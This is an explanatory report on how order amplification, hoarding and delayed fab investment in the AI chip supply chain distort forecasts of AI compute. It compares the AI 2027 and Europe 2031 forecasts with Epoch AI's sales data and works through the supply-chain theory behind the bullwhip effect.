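# The bullwhip effect in chip supply and how it distorts AI compute forecasts

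## How chips become AI compute, and which figures forecasters can see

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Almost all of it comes from specialized processors that a handful of companies design and even fewer manufacture. To forecast how much compute the world will have in two or five years, people therefore look at chip orders, factory plans and shipments. This evidence is hard to interpret, because a doubling of chip orders may not mean that the future supply of AI compute will double.

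Usually it has not, or at least not on the same schedule. NVIDIA is the largest designer of AI chips. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that customers' forecasts implied the business would double in the following year, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70 percent. A forecaster who used customers' plans to estimate supply would have overestimated growth by about 30 percentage points. Forecasters can also make other errors, some of which lead to estimates that are too low.

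Compute forecasts matter because many AI timelines, meaning forecasts of the date at which AI reaches a stated capability, take compute as an input. Developers have repeatedly obtained better models by training with more compute. Researchers also need compute to test ideas before they commit to a large training run, and finished models need it to run. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, estimated on the August call that an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) uses 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using a model directly. A forecaster can therefore project compute, assume a relation between compute and capability, and derive a date. Better algorithms and data also drive progress, and forecasters disagree about how much weight compute deserves. But compute is easier to project than a research breakthrough because forecasters can draw on information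 about factories, contracts and quarterly accounts.

### From chipmaking equipment to a running workload

NVIDIA and AMD design AI chips to sell, while Google and Amazon design them mainly for their own data centers, with outside help. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, lists Broadcom as Google's partner and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon all outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC of Taiwan.

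Making chips requires a factory, or fab, and machines to equip it. The leading American and European toolmakers are Applied Materials and ASML, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. In remarks SemiWiki reproduced, TSMC's chairman C.C. Wei told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up.

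Inside a working fab the wait is far shorter. TSMC makes many copies of the processor circuit on a disc of silicon, the logic wafer, and each copy becomes a separate die. By Epoch AI's estimate TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's fabrication at this advanced level, and the logic step comes roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. (In the notes to a related dataset, Epoch AI assumes 12 weeks.)

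High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor die. It is a stack of memory dies that can feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. It has become the most expensive part of the chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), HBM rose from about half of designers' component spending in early 2024 to about two thirds by late 2025, partly because newer chips carry much more of it. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200.

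TSMC joins the processor dies and memory stacks in a packaging process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The dies and stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows much denser connections than ordinary packaging, and the whole assembly sits on a base called the substrate. Packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipment, so the memory has to be on hand by then. Other firms also take part in this step. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it was working with Amkor and SPIL to expand packaging capacity, and with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand substrate supply. Kinsus aims to have its additional capacity in place in the third quarter of 2028.

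An AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging, and whichever is scarcest limits output, so doubling an order for wafers while memory is sold out produces no additional AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's supply of HBM (memory) and CoWoS (packaging) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers. Its components explorer gives a lower figure for CoWoS, 80 to 85 percent once TSMC had expanded. Phones, PCs and networking equipment take much of the remaining logic, so a designer short of wafers could outbid a phone company, while one short of memory mostly had to wait for new production lines. Packaging was the main constraint until early 2025, then memory.

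The packaged chip then goes into a server. Foxconn assembles systems for NVIDIA, and Dell and HPE sell AI servers to businesses. Assembly probably takes weeks or a few months when every part is on hand, but Manufacturing Dive reports that shortages have led Dell and HPE to extend their waiting times.

The server also needs a building, cooling and electricity. Huang said land, power and the bare building are often two to three years out, so operators have to start on a site well before the chips for it exist. If the two schedules don't match, operators can end up with chips without power or a powered hall without chips. The order becomes usable compute only once the chip is installed and running a training job or processing users' requests.

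Together, these times suggest that an order that fits within existing capacity can become working compute in about half a year if a powered site is ready. An order that requires a new fab takes roughly three to five years, and a doubling of orders can mean either delay.

### The figures in public view

Forecasters cannot observe most of this directly. They have seven kinds of figure, which appear roughly in the order below.

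| Figure | Who publishes it | How early it appears | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced spending | Cloud companies, with their quarterly results | A year or more before the compute runs | Money that buyers intend to spend, on buildings and power as well as chips |
| Orders and supply commitments | Chip designers, in quarterly accounts; buyers, now and then | Months to several years before delivery | The value of promised purchases |
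| Equipment purchases | Chipmakers, as capital budgets; toolmakers, as sales | Up to several years before the new output | Spending on the means of production |
| Factory capacity | Chipmakers, in part; market analysts | Opening dates one to three years ahead | The most that factories could produce |
| Chips shipped | Chip designers, as revenue | About three weeks after the quarter ends | Sales in dollars |
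| Chips installed | Data center operators and their suppliers, irregularly | After delivery, often by months | Chips or gigawatts in place |
| Compute in use | Nobody on a regular basis | Late, if at all | Chips that are powered and running |

Announced spending is the earliest figure forecasters can see, and the roughest guide to compute. Kress cited expectations that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies would be nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. That money also covers much besides chips, and companies can revise their plans every quarter.

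Orders get a lot of press attention, though few are public. NVIDIA does not publish a full list of what customers have ordered, but it does publish its supply commitments, which are contractual promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity. These came to $50.3 billion in the company's finance commentary of November 2025, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. A year later Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported commitments of $390 billion, and $540 billion to suppliers and customers together. If the $50.3 billion and the $390 billion cover the same kinds of promise, the total grew almost eightfold in a year when NVIDIA's quarterly data center revenue roughly doubled. Forecasters should not treat that as an eightfold increase in chip supply, because the contracts run for years, and a longer contract raises the total without adding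 to any one year's supply. According to Kress, the largest parts fall in the first three years.

Forecasters first see equipment purchases in capital budgets. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company raised its budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent going to advanced process technologies and 10 to 20 percent to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Some of the spending brings results soon, because TSMC is also converting existing tools from its 5-nanometer generation of chips to the newer 3-nanometer one. New fabs take longer. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said three further 3-nanometer fabs would reach volume production in the first half of 2027 in Tainan, the second half of 2027 in Arizona, and 2028 in Japan.

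TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on outside estimates. These put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Even a correct capacity figure is only an upper limit on output, which also depends on how many chips are free of defects and whether the memory arrives.

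Shipments are the most reliable of the regularly published figures. On November 17, 2026, NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, up 110 percent from a year earlier. But revenue is hard to convert into compute. NVIDIA puts its potential revenue per gigawatt of data center at about $25 billion for its Blackwell generation of chips and $40 billion for its successor, Vera Rubin. At those rates, if revenue rose 70 percent during a complete switch from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, the chips sold would fill only about 6 percent more gigawatts, although each gigawatt would do far more computation.

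AI chips differ in computing power, so forecasters count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of a single NVIDIA H100 chip. A chip two and a half times as powerful counts as 2.5 H100e. Companies rarely publish chip numbers, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue and estimated prices. The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips made and not yet retired.

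Compute in use is the part of that stock that is installed, powered and running, and evidence on it is limited. Kress expected neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to finish 2026 with 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, up from about 3 at the end of 2025. She described NVIDIA's compute as "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". This suggests a tight rental market, but NVIDIA is the seller. Customers can leave rented chips idle for part of the day, and the remark does not cover chips that are still waiting for a site.

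### The bullwhip effect and its neighbors

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more than the demand behind them, with the variation growing further up the supply chain. This can happen even when every firm acts sensibly. Suppose cloud companies buy 100 servers a month, and then 110. The server maker, the chip designer and the chip factory each keep one month's demand in stock, and each assumes that next month will be like this one. When demand rises, each firm orders enough to replace what it has just sold, plus a bit more to enlarge its stock. Quantities below are in servers' worth of goods.

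| Month | Servers that cloud companies buy | Chips that the server maker orders | Production that the designer orders | Materials that the factory orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |

In this example, a 10 percent rise in server purchases becomes an 80 percent jump in orders for materials, and those orders collapse a month later even though cloud companies never cut their purchases. The usual measure of this effect is the bullwhip ratio, which is the variance of the orders a firm places divided by the variance of the demand it receives. A ratio above 1 means amplification, and the server maker's ratio over these four months is about 2.7. Stock rules are only one of several causes, and real firms behave less mechanically than the ones in this example.

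This order amplification could push orders and supply commitments above real need while demand is rising, and below it afterwards. Equipment purchases could swing more because they are further up the supply chain. Cloud companies' spending plans are closer to the final use of compute and should be distorted less, though they are also guesses about demand. Shipments are somewhat protected during a shortage because a factory that is already full cannot fill phantom orders. These are orders beyond real need that buyers place to get a larger share of scarce supply and will probably cancel.

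Capacity hoarding means reserving or holding more chips, memory or factory output than a company currently needs, for fear of shortage or to keep them from rivals. It too inflates orders and commitments. Because hoarded goods do leave the factory, it can also push shipments and the compute stock above the compute in use. For example, about 38 percent of the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last quarter of 2024 fell outside Epoch AI's estimate of what the four big American designers used, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of American export controls. Anyone who converted that quarter's HBM output directly into finished chips would have counted too many for the following months, and perhaps too few later, when the stockpile came into use.

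Delayed factory investment can make compute forecasts too low or too high. While new fabs are under construction, capacity and shipments stay below demand, and a forecaster who extends the recent growth in capacity or shipments may predict too little compute for the years after the fabs open. Fabs planned at the height of a boom may open after demand has eased, in which case capacity would overstate the number of chips companies will make.

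## How published compute forecasts use supply figures

Public forecasts of AI compute seldom use orders directly, because companies keep most orders private. Forecasters rely instead on suppliers' expansion plans, past growth in shipments, or a physical limit such as the number of machines that can make advanced chips.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI progresses very quickly through 2027. The accompanying *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That rate is the product of 1.35x annual growth in computation per unit of chip area, in line with the historical trend, and 1.65x annual growth in the chip area produced.

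Dean based the 1.65 on supply figures for logic wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. He concluded that wafers were plentiful, because AI chips had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer output in 2023, and some reports put those lines at as little as 70 percent of capacity. He therefore expected packaging and memory to limit growth. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging by 1.6x a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected that demand for its memory would grow by 1.6x. Production of both had reportedly grown 2.5x in 2024, so Dean guessed that suppliers would exceed the 1.6x figures and put the raw expansion at 2x. He then divided by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to package and need taller stacks of memory, and rounded the result from 1.67 to 1.65.

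The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving the forecast very close to what the suppliers had announced. TSMC's 1.6x figure was a plan for its own factories, while SK Hynix's 1.6x figure was a projection of demand. That projection presumably rested on what customers said they would buy, so any exaggeration by them could have passed into the forecast.

Epoch AI had already used the same TSMC plan and SK Hynix projection in a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030. It expected production of AI processors to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Because that range was so wide, its estimate of the compute available for training in 2030 ran from 20 million to 400 million H100e. Dean's 65 percent is in the middle of the growth range, but the agreement is weak evidence for either forecast, since both relied on statements from the same two companies.

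For 2027, Dean raised his figure for average chip performance from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, because in the scenario AI companies automate some chip design by then. This adds about 9 percent to the year's forecast output, and readers who doubt the scenario can remove that increase. After 2027, he expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year.

### The Europe 2031 forecast

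Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts global AI compute at around 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. Annual growth had slowed from 3.4x in the past to 2.2x at the time of writing, and is expected to fall to 1.25x by 2031. The project started from the *AI 2027* team's earlier projection of 435 gigawatts by 2030 and lowered it, mainly because of a coming shortage of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

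Europe 2031 bases the past slowdown on shipments, citing Epoch AI's estimates of the power that AI chips draw, so the past growth rates are in gigawatts. They can't be compared directly with Dean's 2.25x, which is in H100e, because new chips do more computation per watt and compute in H100e therefore grows faster than power. The unit also changes each country's apparent share of compute. China has about 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100e, because its chips are less efficient.

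To check its forecast, Europe 2031 used an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel and assumed about 700 EUV machines by 2031. In theory, these could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onward. If half their capacity went to AI chips, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly above that forecast.

This check is fairly weak because it depends heavily on the one-half assumption. After subtracting the 30 gigawatts that already existed, the forecast requires about 340 gigawatts of new compute, or 39 to 44 percent of everything the machines could make. In 2025 the four big American designers used around a tenth of advanced logic wafers. Wafer share is not the same as share of lithography capacity, but AI's share would clearly have to grow several times over. The check also doesn't test demand, so if demand fell away in 2029, the forecast would still pass despite being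 too high.

To estimate Europe's share of the total, Europe 2031 added up existing and announced data centers of 10 megawatts or more, assuming that most of the announced ones would go ahead. That gives about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. Europe 2031 acknowledges that developers may never build some of these sites, and that other sites are not yet public.

### Epoch AI's counts of chips sold

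Any forecast also needs an estimate of how much compute already exists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database provides one, and other forecasters extrapolate from it. It counts chips that designers have delivered and that are ready to install, so chips enter the count after they are ordered but before they run workloads. It does not subtract retired chips.

Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's chip sales by dividing the company's quarterly AI computing revenue among chip models, using management's comments, and then dividing each model's share by its estimated price. The results can be checked against Huang's statement that, by October 2025, NVIDIA had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, so it was about 15 percent too low for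 Blackwell, the generation that mattered most by then.

Shipment estimates depend heavily on assumed chip prices. When Epoch AI fixed a bug that had set NVIDIA's prices too high, its count of H100s and H200s rose above what the company had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. A disclosed total constrains such an estimate, but estimates for other designers are less constrained. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts 2025 shipments of Amazon's Trainium2 chip at about 2 million, while Epoch AI's later work on components uses about 1.1 million. The revision is large for Amazon but amounts to only about 0.6 million H100e, less than 5 percent of all the compute sold that year.

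Growth rates also depend on the starting date. Using data from 2022 onward, Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter was growing by 3.3x a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October 2026 it gave a rate of about 2.5x a year since 2024, which is lower because the newer period leaves out the surge of 2023. Over two years, the first rate implies roughly elevenfold growth and the second about sixfold.

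A second dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, estimates how much of the world's wafers, packaging and memory went into AI chips. The parts of a chip sold in April were mostly used before April, so Epoch AI moves component use back by 8 weeks for packaging and memory, and by 10 weeks for logic, which it counts when TSMC finishes the wafer. In practice, it assigns two thirds of the packaging and memory in a quarter's sales to the previous quarter. When sales grow by 25 percent a quarter, or roughly 2.5x a year, the memory used in a quarter exceeds the memory in the chips sold that quarter by about 17 percent. A forecaster who skips this adjustment will think that memory makers have spare output or that someone is hoarding memory.

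The method is harder to apply at the end of the data, where the next quarter's sales are not yet known. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI used inventory to fill in the missing figures. In January 2026 the company held $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of $3.8 billion in raw materials, $8.8 billion in unfinished goods and $8.8 billion in finished goods. Epoch AI attributed 70 to 80 percent of the total to AI processors, matching their share of revenue, and divided by the cost of making each chip to estimate the number of units. It assumed that about 70 percent of the unfinished chips had already reached packaging, and that finished chips and those close to completion would ship within roughly one quarter.

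Epoch AI admits that this last assumption is "not strictly true" but considers it sensible for a company whose chips are in such demand. For AMD, it treated some of the stock as chips that had failed to sell, because AMD's finished goods had doubled during 2025, from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, and one of its AI chips had sold worse than expected. Both choices seem reasonable for measuring the past, but a forecaster can't easily tell from a balance sheet whether the chips in a growing inventory are about to ship or the orders for them are about to disappear.

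### The 700,000 H200s

According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, NVIDIA held roughly 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once the American government allowed it. At a production cost of $3,480 each, they were worth about $2.4 billion, more than a quarter of the value of NVIDIA's finished goods. Epoch AI excluded them before converting the value of the remaining inventory into a number of newer chips. It estimated that NVIDIA had completed most of the H200s in the middle of 2025, with 45 percent in the third quarter.

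The H200s in stock did not sell within a quarter. In April, TrendForce (2026) wrote that H200 deliveries depended on relations between the United States and China, and cut its forecast for the Hopper generation from 10 percent of NVIDIA's high-end shipments to 7 percent. The first H200s reached China under a new license only in the summer. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that they made up less than 1 percent of NVIDIA's $89 billion in data center revenue that quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, that is fewer than 36,000 chips, or about 5 percent of the stock. NVIDIA's forecast for the following quarter included no data center computing revenue from China. The company may have sold some of the remaining H200s elsewhere.

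How a forecaster should count these chips depends on what the forecast measures. They used up wafers, packaging and memory, so they belong in any estimate of what factories can produce, and they are also part of the compute stock. But they had produced no revenue, so a count of sales leaves them out, and they were not running any workloads. In H100e, they equal about 5 percent of the compute sold in 2025. Miscounting them causes a modest error in a global forecast and a large one in a forecast of Chinese compute.

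In this case, a change in export rules rather than a fall in demand held up the sales. Similarly, in April 2025, new restrictions stranded 600,000 to 700,000 of NVIDIA's H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and the company wrote down $1.9 billion. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's computing power, so the stranded chips amounted to only around 100,000 H100e.

### How the AI 2027 forecast compares with the outcome

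Dean's forecast is old enough to test. The table's figures are in millions of H100e. The "Running" figures assume that chips take one or two quarters to go from sale to operation, as in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| | Dean, April 2025 | From Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| New compute in 2024 | 5 | 5.3 |
| New compute in 2025 | 11 | 13 to 14 |
| New compute in 2026 | 25 | 29 to 34, on trend |
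| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 | 20 sold, 12 to 16 running |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 40 | 49 to 54 sold, 31 to 42 running, on trend |

The figures for 2026 are extrapolations. The lower ones start from the last quarter of 2025 and apply growth of 2.5x a year, and the higher ones multiply total 2025 sales by 2.5. Epoch AI's recent figure for Google's chips fits this trend well. It was 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times as much as a year earlier.

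Dean's forecast of "available" compute for the end of 2025 was about 10 percent too low if "available" means chips sold, but between 12 and 50 percent too high if it means chips running. The lag between sale and operation is uncertain. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months and later that year that it took place "within weeks", but NVIDIA may book a sale to a server maker well before any cloud company receives the machine.

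Some other differences are small. Dean measured processing performance as operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, while Epoch AI uses only 8-bit operations, but both measures give most chips the same performance relative to an H100. Dean left out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. By Epoch AI's figures, such chips made up 12 percent of the compute sold in 2024 but only 1 percent in the first nine months of 2025. Dean's total rises each year by slightly less than that year's production, apparently to allow for retired chips.

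Dean expected AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, while Europe 2031 puts capacity at about 30 gigawatts for nearly the same date. The number of chips explains little of this gap. Epoch AI notes that a data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, once servers, networking and cooling are included. The rated power of all the AI chips sold by then was about 13 gigawatts, close to Dean's total, and doubling it gives 26. Dean seems to have been roughly right about the chips but to have allowed too little power for the other equipment and cooling.

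The close match in total compute was also partly luck, because Dean's starting stock was too high and the forecast 2025 output was too low, and these errors partly cancelled. Dean started from 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, whereas Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million. Those estimates omit some smaller makers and older chips, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

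The low figure for 2025 seems to come from the allowance for difficulty. Without the division by 1.2, Dean's method gives growth of 1.35 × 2, or 2.7x, which matches Epoch AI's later estimate of growth in new compute that year. An exact match in one year proves little, but packaging data also support this explanation. They need careful reading because a year's output depends on capacity throughout the year, and the available estimates are for year-end. The midpoints of those estimates for CoWoS capacity are 37,500 wafers a month for 2024, 70,000 for 2025 and an expected 100,000 for 2026, which gives growth of 1.9x and then 1.4x. Assuming steady expansion between those dates, average capacity grew about 2.1x in 2025 and should grow about 1.6x in 2026. Dean's guess that suppliers would beat their plans was right for 2025, and the original plan looks about right for 2026.

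Capacity was also a poor guide to output. The four designers in Epoch AI's data used 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 83 to 86 percent in each of the next three quarters, because memory had become the main constraint. Anyone who assumed that AI chip output grew as fast as packaging would have overestimated output for the rest of 2025. In 2026, output can grow faster than capacity for a while as existing lines fill. This and better chips may explain how compute sold can grow 2.5x in a year when packaging grows only 1.6x.

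Dean's view that wafers would not limit AI chips until after 2027 is harder to judge. It held up in 2025. By 2026, TSMC was converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production and adding 3-nanometer fabs, and Europe 2031 forecast that lithography would become the main limit on growth. This suggests that capacity on the newest production lines became tight sooner than Dean expected, which would be easy to miss in his figures because they combine 5- and 3-nanometer production. This evidence does not establish that wafers, rather than memory, set the limit in 2026. Europe 2031's forecast also does not show that Dean was wrong, since most of the slowdown it describes comes later in the decade, when he also expected one.

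The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It judged compute growth "mostly on pace", with a possible exception for the largest single training run. Across all its quantitative measures, it found progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The team gave the compute predictions less weight because they made up seven of the 15 it graded. It explained that most of its uncertainty about timelines comes from how capable an AI system a given amount of compute will produce.

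### Orders, capacity plans and shipments

None of these forecasts uses orders as its main input. The inputs closest to orders are SK Hynix's projection of demand, which supplied half of Dean's case for 1.65x, and buyers' spending plans. Epoch AI used spending plans to make a rough forecast in May 2026. The largest cloud companies were increasing capital spending by about 70 percent a year and expected to continue, while chips had become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives 2.2x, and Epoch AI suggested a range of 2x to 3x. If cloud companies cut their spending plans, a forecast like this would fall too.

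Dean and the 2024 Epoch AI study relied mostly on capacity plans. These plans are less volatile than orders because suppliers have to spend their own money on them. But TSMC and SK Hynix decide how much to build based on what customers ask for, so exaggerated orders can still distort these forecasts if suppliers believe them. Europe 2031 used shipments for its recent trend, a judgment about lithography for later years, and machine capacity only as an upper limit.

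Epoch AI bases its chip counts on shipments, supplemented by inventory data for the latest quarter, so its sales figures exclude cancelled orders but include hoarded chips.

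## Why orders swing more than demand, in theory

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives the standard explanation of why orders swing more than demand. It starts with an imaginary buyer whose orders vary exactly as much as its sales. This buyer does not use past sales to forecast, always receives what it ordered after a fixed wait, pays no fixed cost for placing an order, and faces a constant price. Its best policy is to keep the same target stock, so each period it orders what it sold in the previous one.

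Any one of four causes can make orders vary more than demand: forecasting from recent sales (which Lee and colleagues call demand signal processing), competition for scarce supply (the rationing game), order batching, and price variation. Lee and colleagues proved that this bullwhip effect would occur even if every buyer acted rationally, so large and sophisticated buyers are not immune. Earlier work had blamed people's misjudgments, which do appear in laboratory games. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' orders for printers swung much more than customer demand, and orders to the company's own chip division swung even more.

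### Forecasting from recent demand

Many firms set a target for the goods they have in stock plus the goods they have already ordered. Each period they order enough to get back to the target. This is the order-up-to rule, and it means that:

order = latest demand + change in target stock

A firm usually sets the target as a multiple of the demand it expects. Suppose a chip designer sells 100 units a quarter and wants four quarters of cover, so its target is 400. Demand then rises to 110, and the designer expects it to stay there. The new target is 440, so the designer orders 150 units, 110 to replace what it sold and 40 to reach the target. A 10 percent rise in demand has raised orders by 50 percent. If demand stays at 110 in the next quarter, the target doesn't change and the order drops back to 110.

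This is the accelerator effect. The extra part of the order depends on the change in demand, so orders can fall while demand is still growing:

| Quarter | Demand | Growth in demand | Target stock | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 10% | 440 | 150 |
| 3 | 121 | 10% | 484 | 165 |
| 4 | 127 | 5% | 508 | 151 |
| 5 | 127 | 0% | 508 | 127 |

In the fourth quarter, demand grows by 5 percent but orders fall by 8 percent. A forecaster who saw only the orders might conclude that the boom had ended.

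Between the second and third quarters, demand grows at a steady 10 percent. Orders are 36 percent above demand but grow at the same rate. When growth is steady, forecasters can therefore use orders to estimate how fast demand is growing, but not how large it is. The trend in orders becomes misleading when demand growth speeds up or slows down, which is when forecasters most want to know the trend in demand.

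The designer in this example wants the extra units and will take delivery, so they are not phantom orders. Orders can also overstate demand only by a limited amount, because over any period total orders exceed total demand by exactly the change in the target stock. In the table, the excess is 108 units over five quarters, on demand of 585. If demand then stayed flat for several years, the excess would amount to only a few percent of total demand.

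A longer lead time has a similar effect, because the buyer needs more cover. If demand is flat at 110 and the designer moves from four quarters of cover to five, it orders 220 units that quarter instead of 110. Lead times tend to lengthen in a shortage, so orders can jump without any change in final demand. This may help explain why NVIDIA's supply commitments grew much faster than its data center revenue. With constant cover and steady growth, the two would have grown at the same rate. The difference could come from longer cover or from an expectation of faster growth.

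Buyers often have good reason to react strongly to recent demand. Lee and colleagues analyzed a buyer whose demand is partly persistent, so a high month tends to be followed by another. If half of any departure from the average carries over to the next period, their formula gives a bullwhip ratio of 1.75 with no lead time, and the ratio approaches 3 as the lead time grows. Although this buyer forecasts as well as anyone could, its orders exaggerate the information they contain about future demand, and a supplier that forecasts from those orders exaggerates it again.

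### Why equipment orders swing more than capacity

The accelerator effect is especially strong for factory equipment, because machines last for years and chipmakers mostly buy them to expand. A chipmaker with 100 machines, for example, buys 10 more to grow by 10 percent in a year, or 20 more to grow by 20 percent. Doubling the growth rate doubles equipment orders, but the chipmaker ends the year with 120 machines instead of 110, only 9 percent more capacity.

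If a chipmaker with 100 machines expands its capacity by 20 percent one year and 10 percent the next, it buys 20 machines and then 12. Its equipment orders fall by 40 percent while its capacity continues to rise. Replacing worn-out machines makes the drop smaller. If 5 percent of machines need replacing each year, purchases fall from 25 to 18, or by 28 percent.

A forecaster should therefore use equipment spending to estimate how much capacity chipmakers will add, then add that to their existing capacity. TSMC's raised capital budget for 2026, for example, is evidence of how much its capacity will grow. Forecasts that assume chip output moves in proportion to such spending will be far too high in a boom and far too low when spending falls.

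### How lead times amplify orders

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, worked out how large the swings should be for a buyer that follows the order-up-to rule and forecasts with a moving average. Their result is a lower bound:

bullwhip ratio ≥ 1 + 2(L+1)/p + 2(L+1)²/p²

L is the lead time and p is the number of past periods in the average, both in the same unit, such as weeks. The formula uses L+1 because each order has to cover the lead time plus the period until the next order.

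Each new week changes the average by the difference between its demand and that of the week that drops out, divided by p. The target stock is L+1 times the average. Let x = (L+1)/p. The order is then (1+x) times the newest week's demand minus x times the dropped week's demand. If demand in different weeks is independent, the variance of the order is [(1+x)² + x²] times the variance of demand, which is the formula above.

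For a buyer that averages the past 26 weeks of demand, a 12-week lead time gives a ratio of 2.5. Cutting the lead time to 8 weeks lowers the ratio to about 1.9. Keeping the 12-week lead time and averaging over a full year lowers it to about 1.6, but makes the buyer slower to notice a real change in demand.

Sharing final demand data with every stage of a supply chain reduces the bullwhip effect but doesn't eliminate it, because each stage still has to forecast over a long lead time. If three stages each have a 12-week lead time and see only the orders from the stage below, their ratios multiply to at least 15.6. If all three can see final demand, Chen and colleagues' formula gives 8.5.

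The bound assumes that demand fluctuates around a stable average, the lead time is fixed, the supplier can always deliver, and the buyer can return surplus goods at no cost. The simple version above also assumes that one week's demand doesn't help predict the next week's. The ratio equals the bound when the buyer keeps no safety stock beyond its multiple of average demand, and can be higher otherwise.

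Even where these assumptions hold, a ratio of 2.5 means that the variance of orders is 2.5 times the variance of demand, not that orders overstate demand by a factor of 2.5. If weekly demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, orders also average 100, with a standard deviation of about 16. One week's orders could differ widely from demand, but over a year most of the differences cancel. Compute forecasters need to know the level and trend of supply, and the bullwhip ratio does not measure an error in either.

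Demand for AI chips has been growing very fast, which also violates the assumption of a stable average. Chen and colleagues also studied demand with a steady upward trend, using a different forecasting method for the buyer. Amplification increased because the buyer had to estimate the trend, regardless of how steep it was. A buyer who wrongly believed that demand was trending would place more variable orders than one who correctly assumed it was flat. Buyers of AI chips are very uncertain about future growth, so the simple bound is probably too low for them, though it is unclear from the theory by how much.

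### Batches and price changes

Firms often combine their needs into one order a month or one a quarter. Suppose three cloud companies each need 100 chips a month and order every three months. If they take turns, the supplier receives one order for 300 chips each month. If they all order in the same month, it receives orders for 900 chips in total that month and none for the next two, though the average is still 300 a month.

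Lee and colleagues proved that, in general, batching leaves average orders unchanged but raises their variance, most of all when buyers order at the same time. They note that some manufacturers received more than 70 percent of a month's orders in its last week. Batching is the easiest of the four causes for a compute forecaster to deal with. A single large order or strong quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but totals over a year or more remove most of the distortion.

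Price changes lead buyers to shift orders from one period to another. If a supplier's price is sometimes low and sometimes high, the buyer does best to aim for a large stock when the price is low and a small one when it is high. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the two targets are 100 and 30 units. The buyer stocks up to 100 while the price is low, then, when the price rises, orders nothing for several periods until its stock falls below 30.

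An expected price rise or export ban should have the same effect, since to the buyer a ban is like an unlimited price rise. The reported Chinese stockpiling of high-bandwidth memory fits this pattern. Such purchases partly replace later ones, so extending the trend from the months before a deadline would overestimate purchases after it.

### The rationing game

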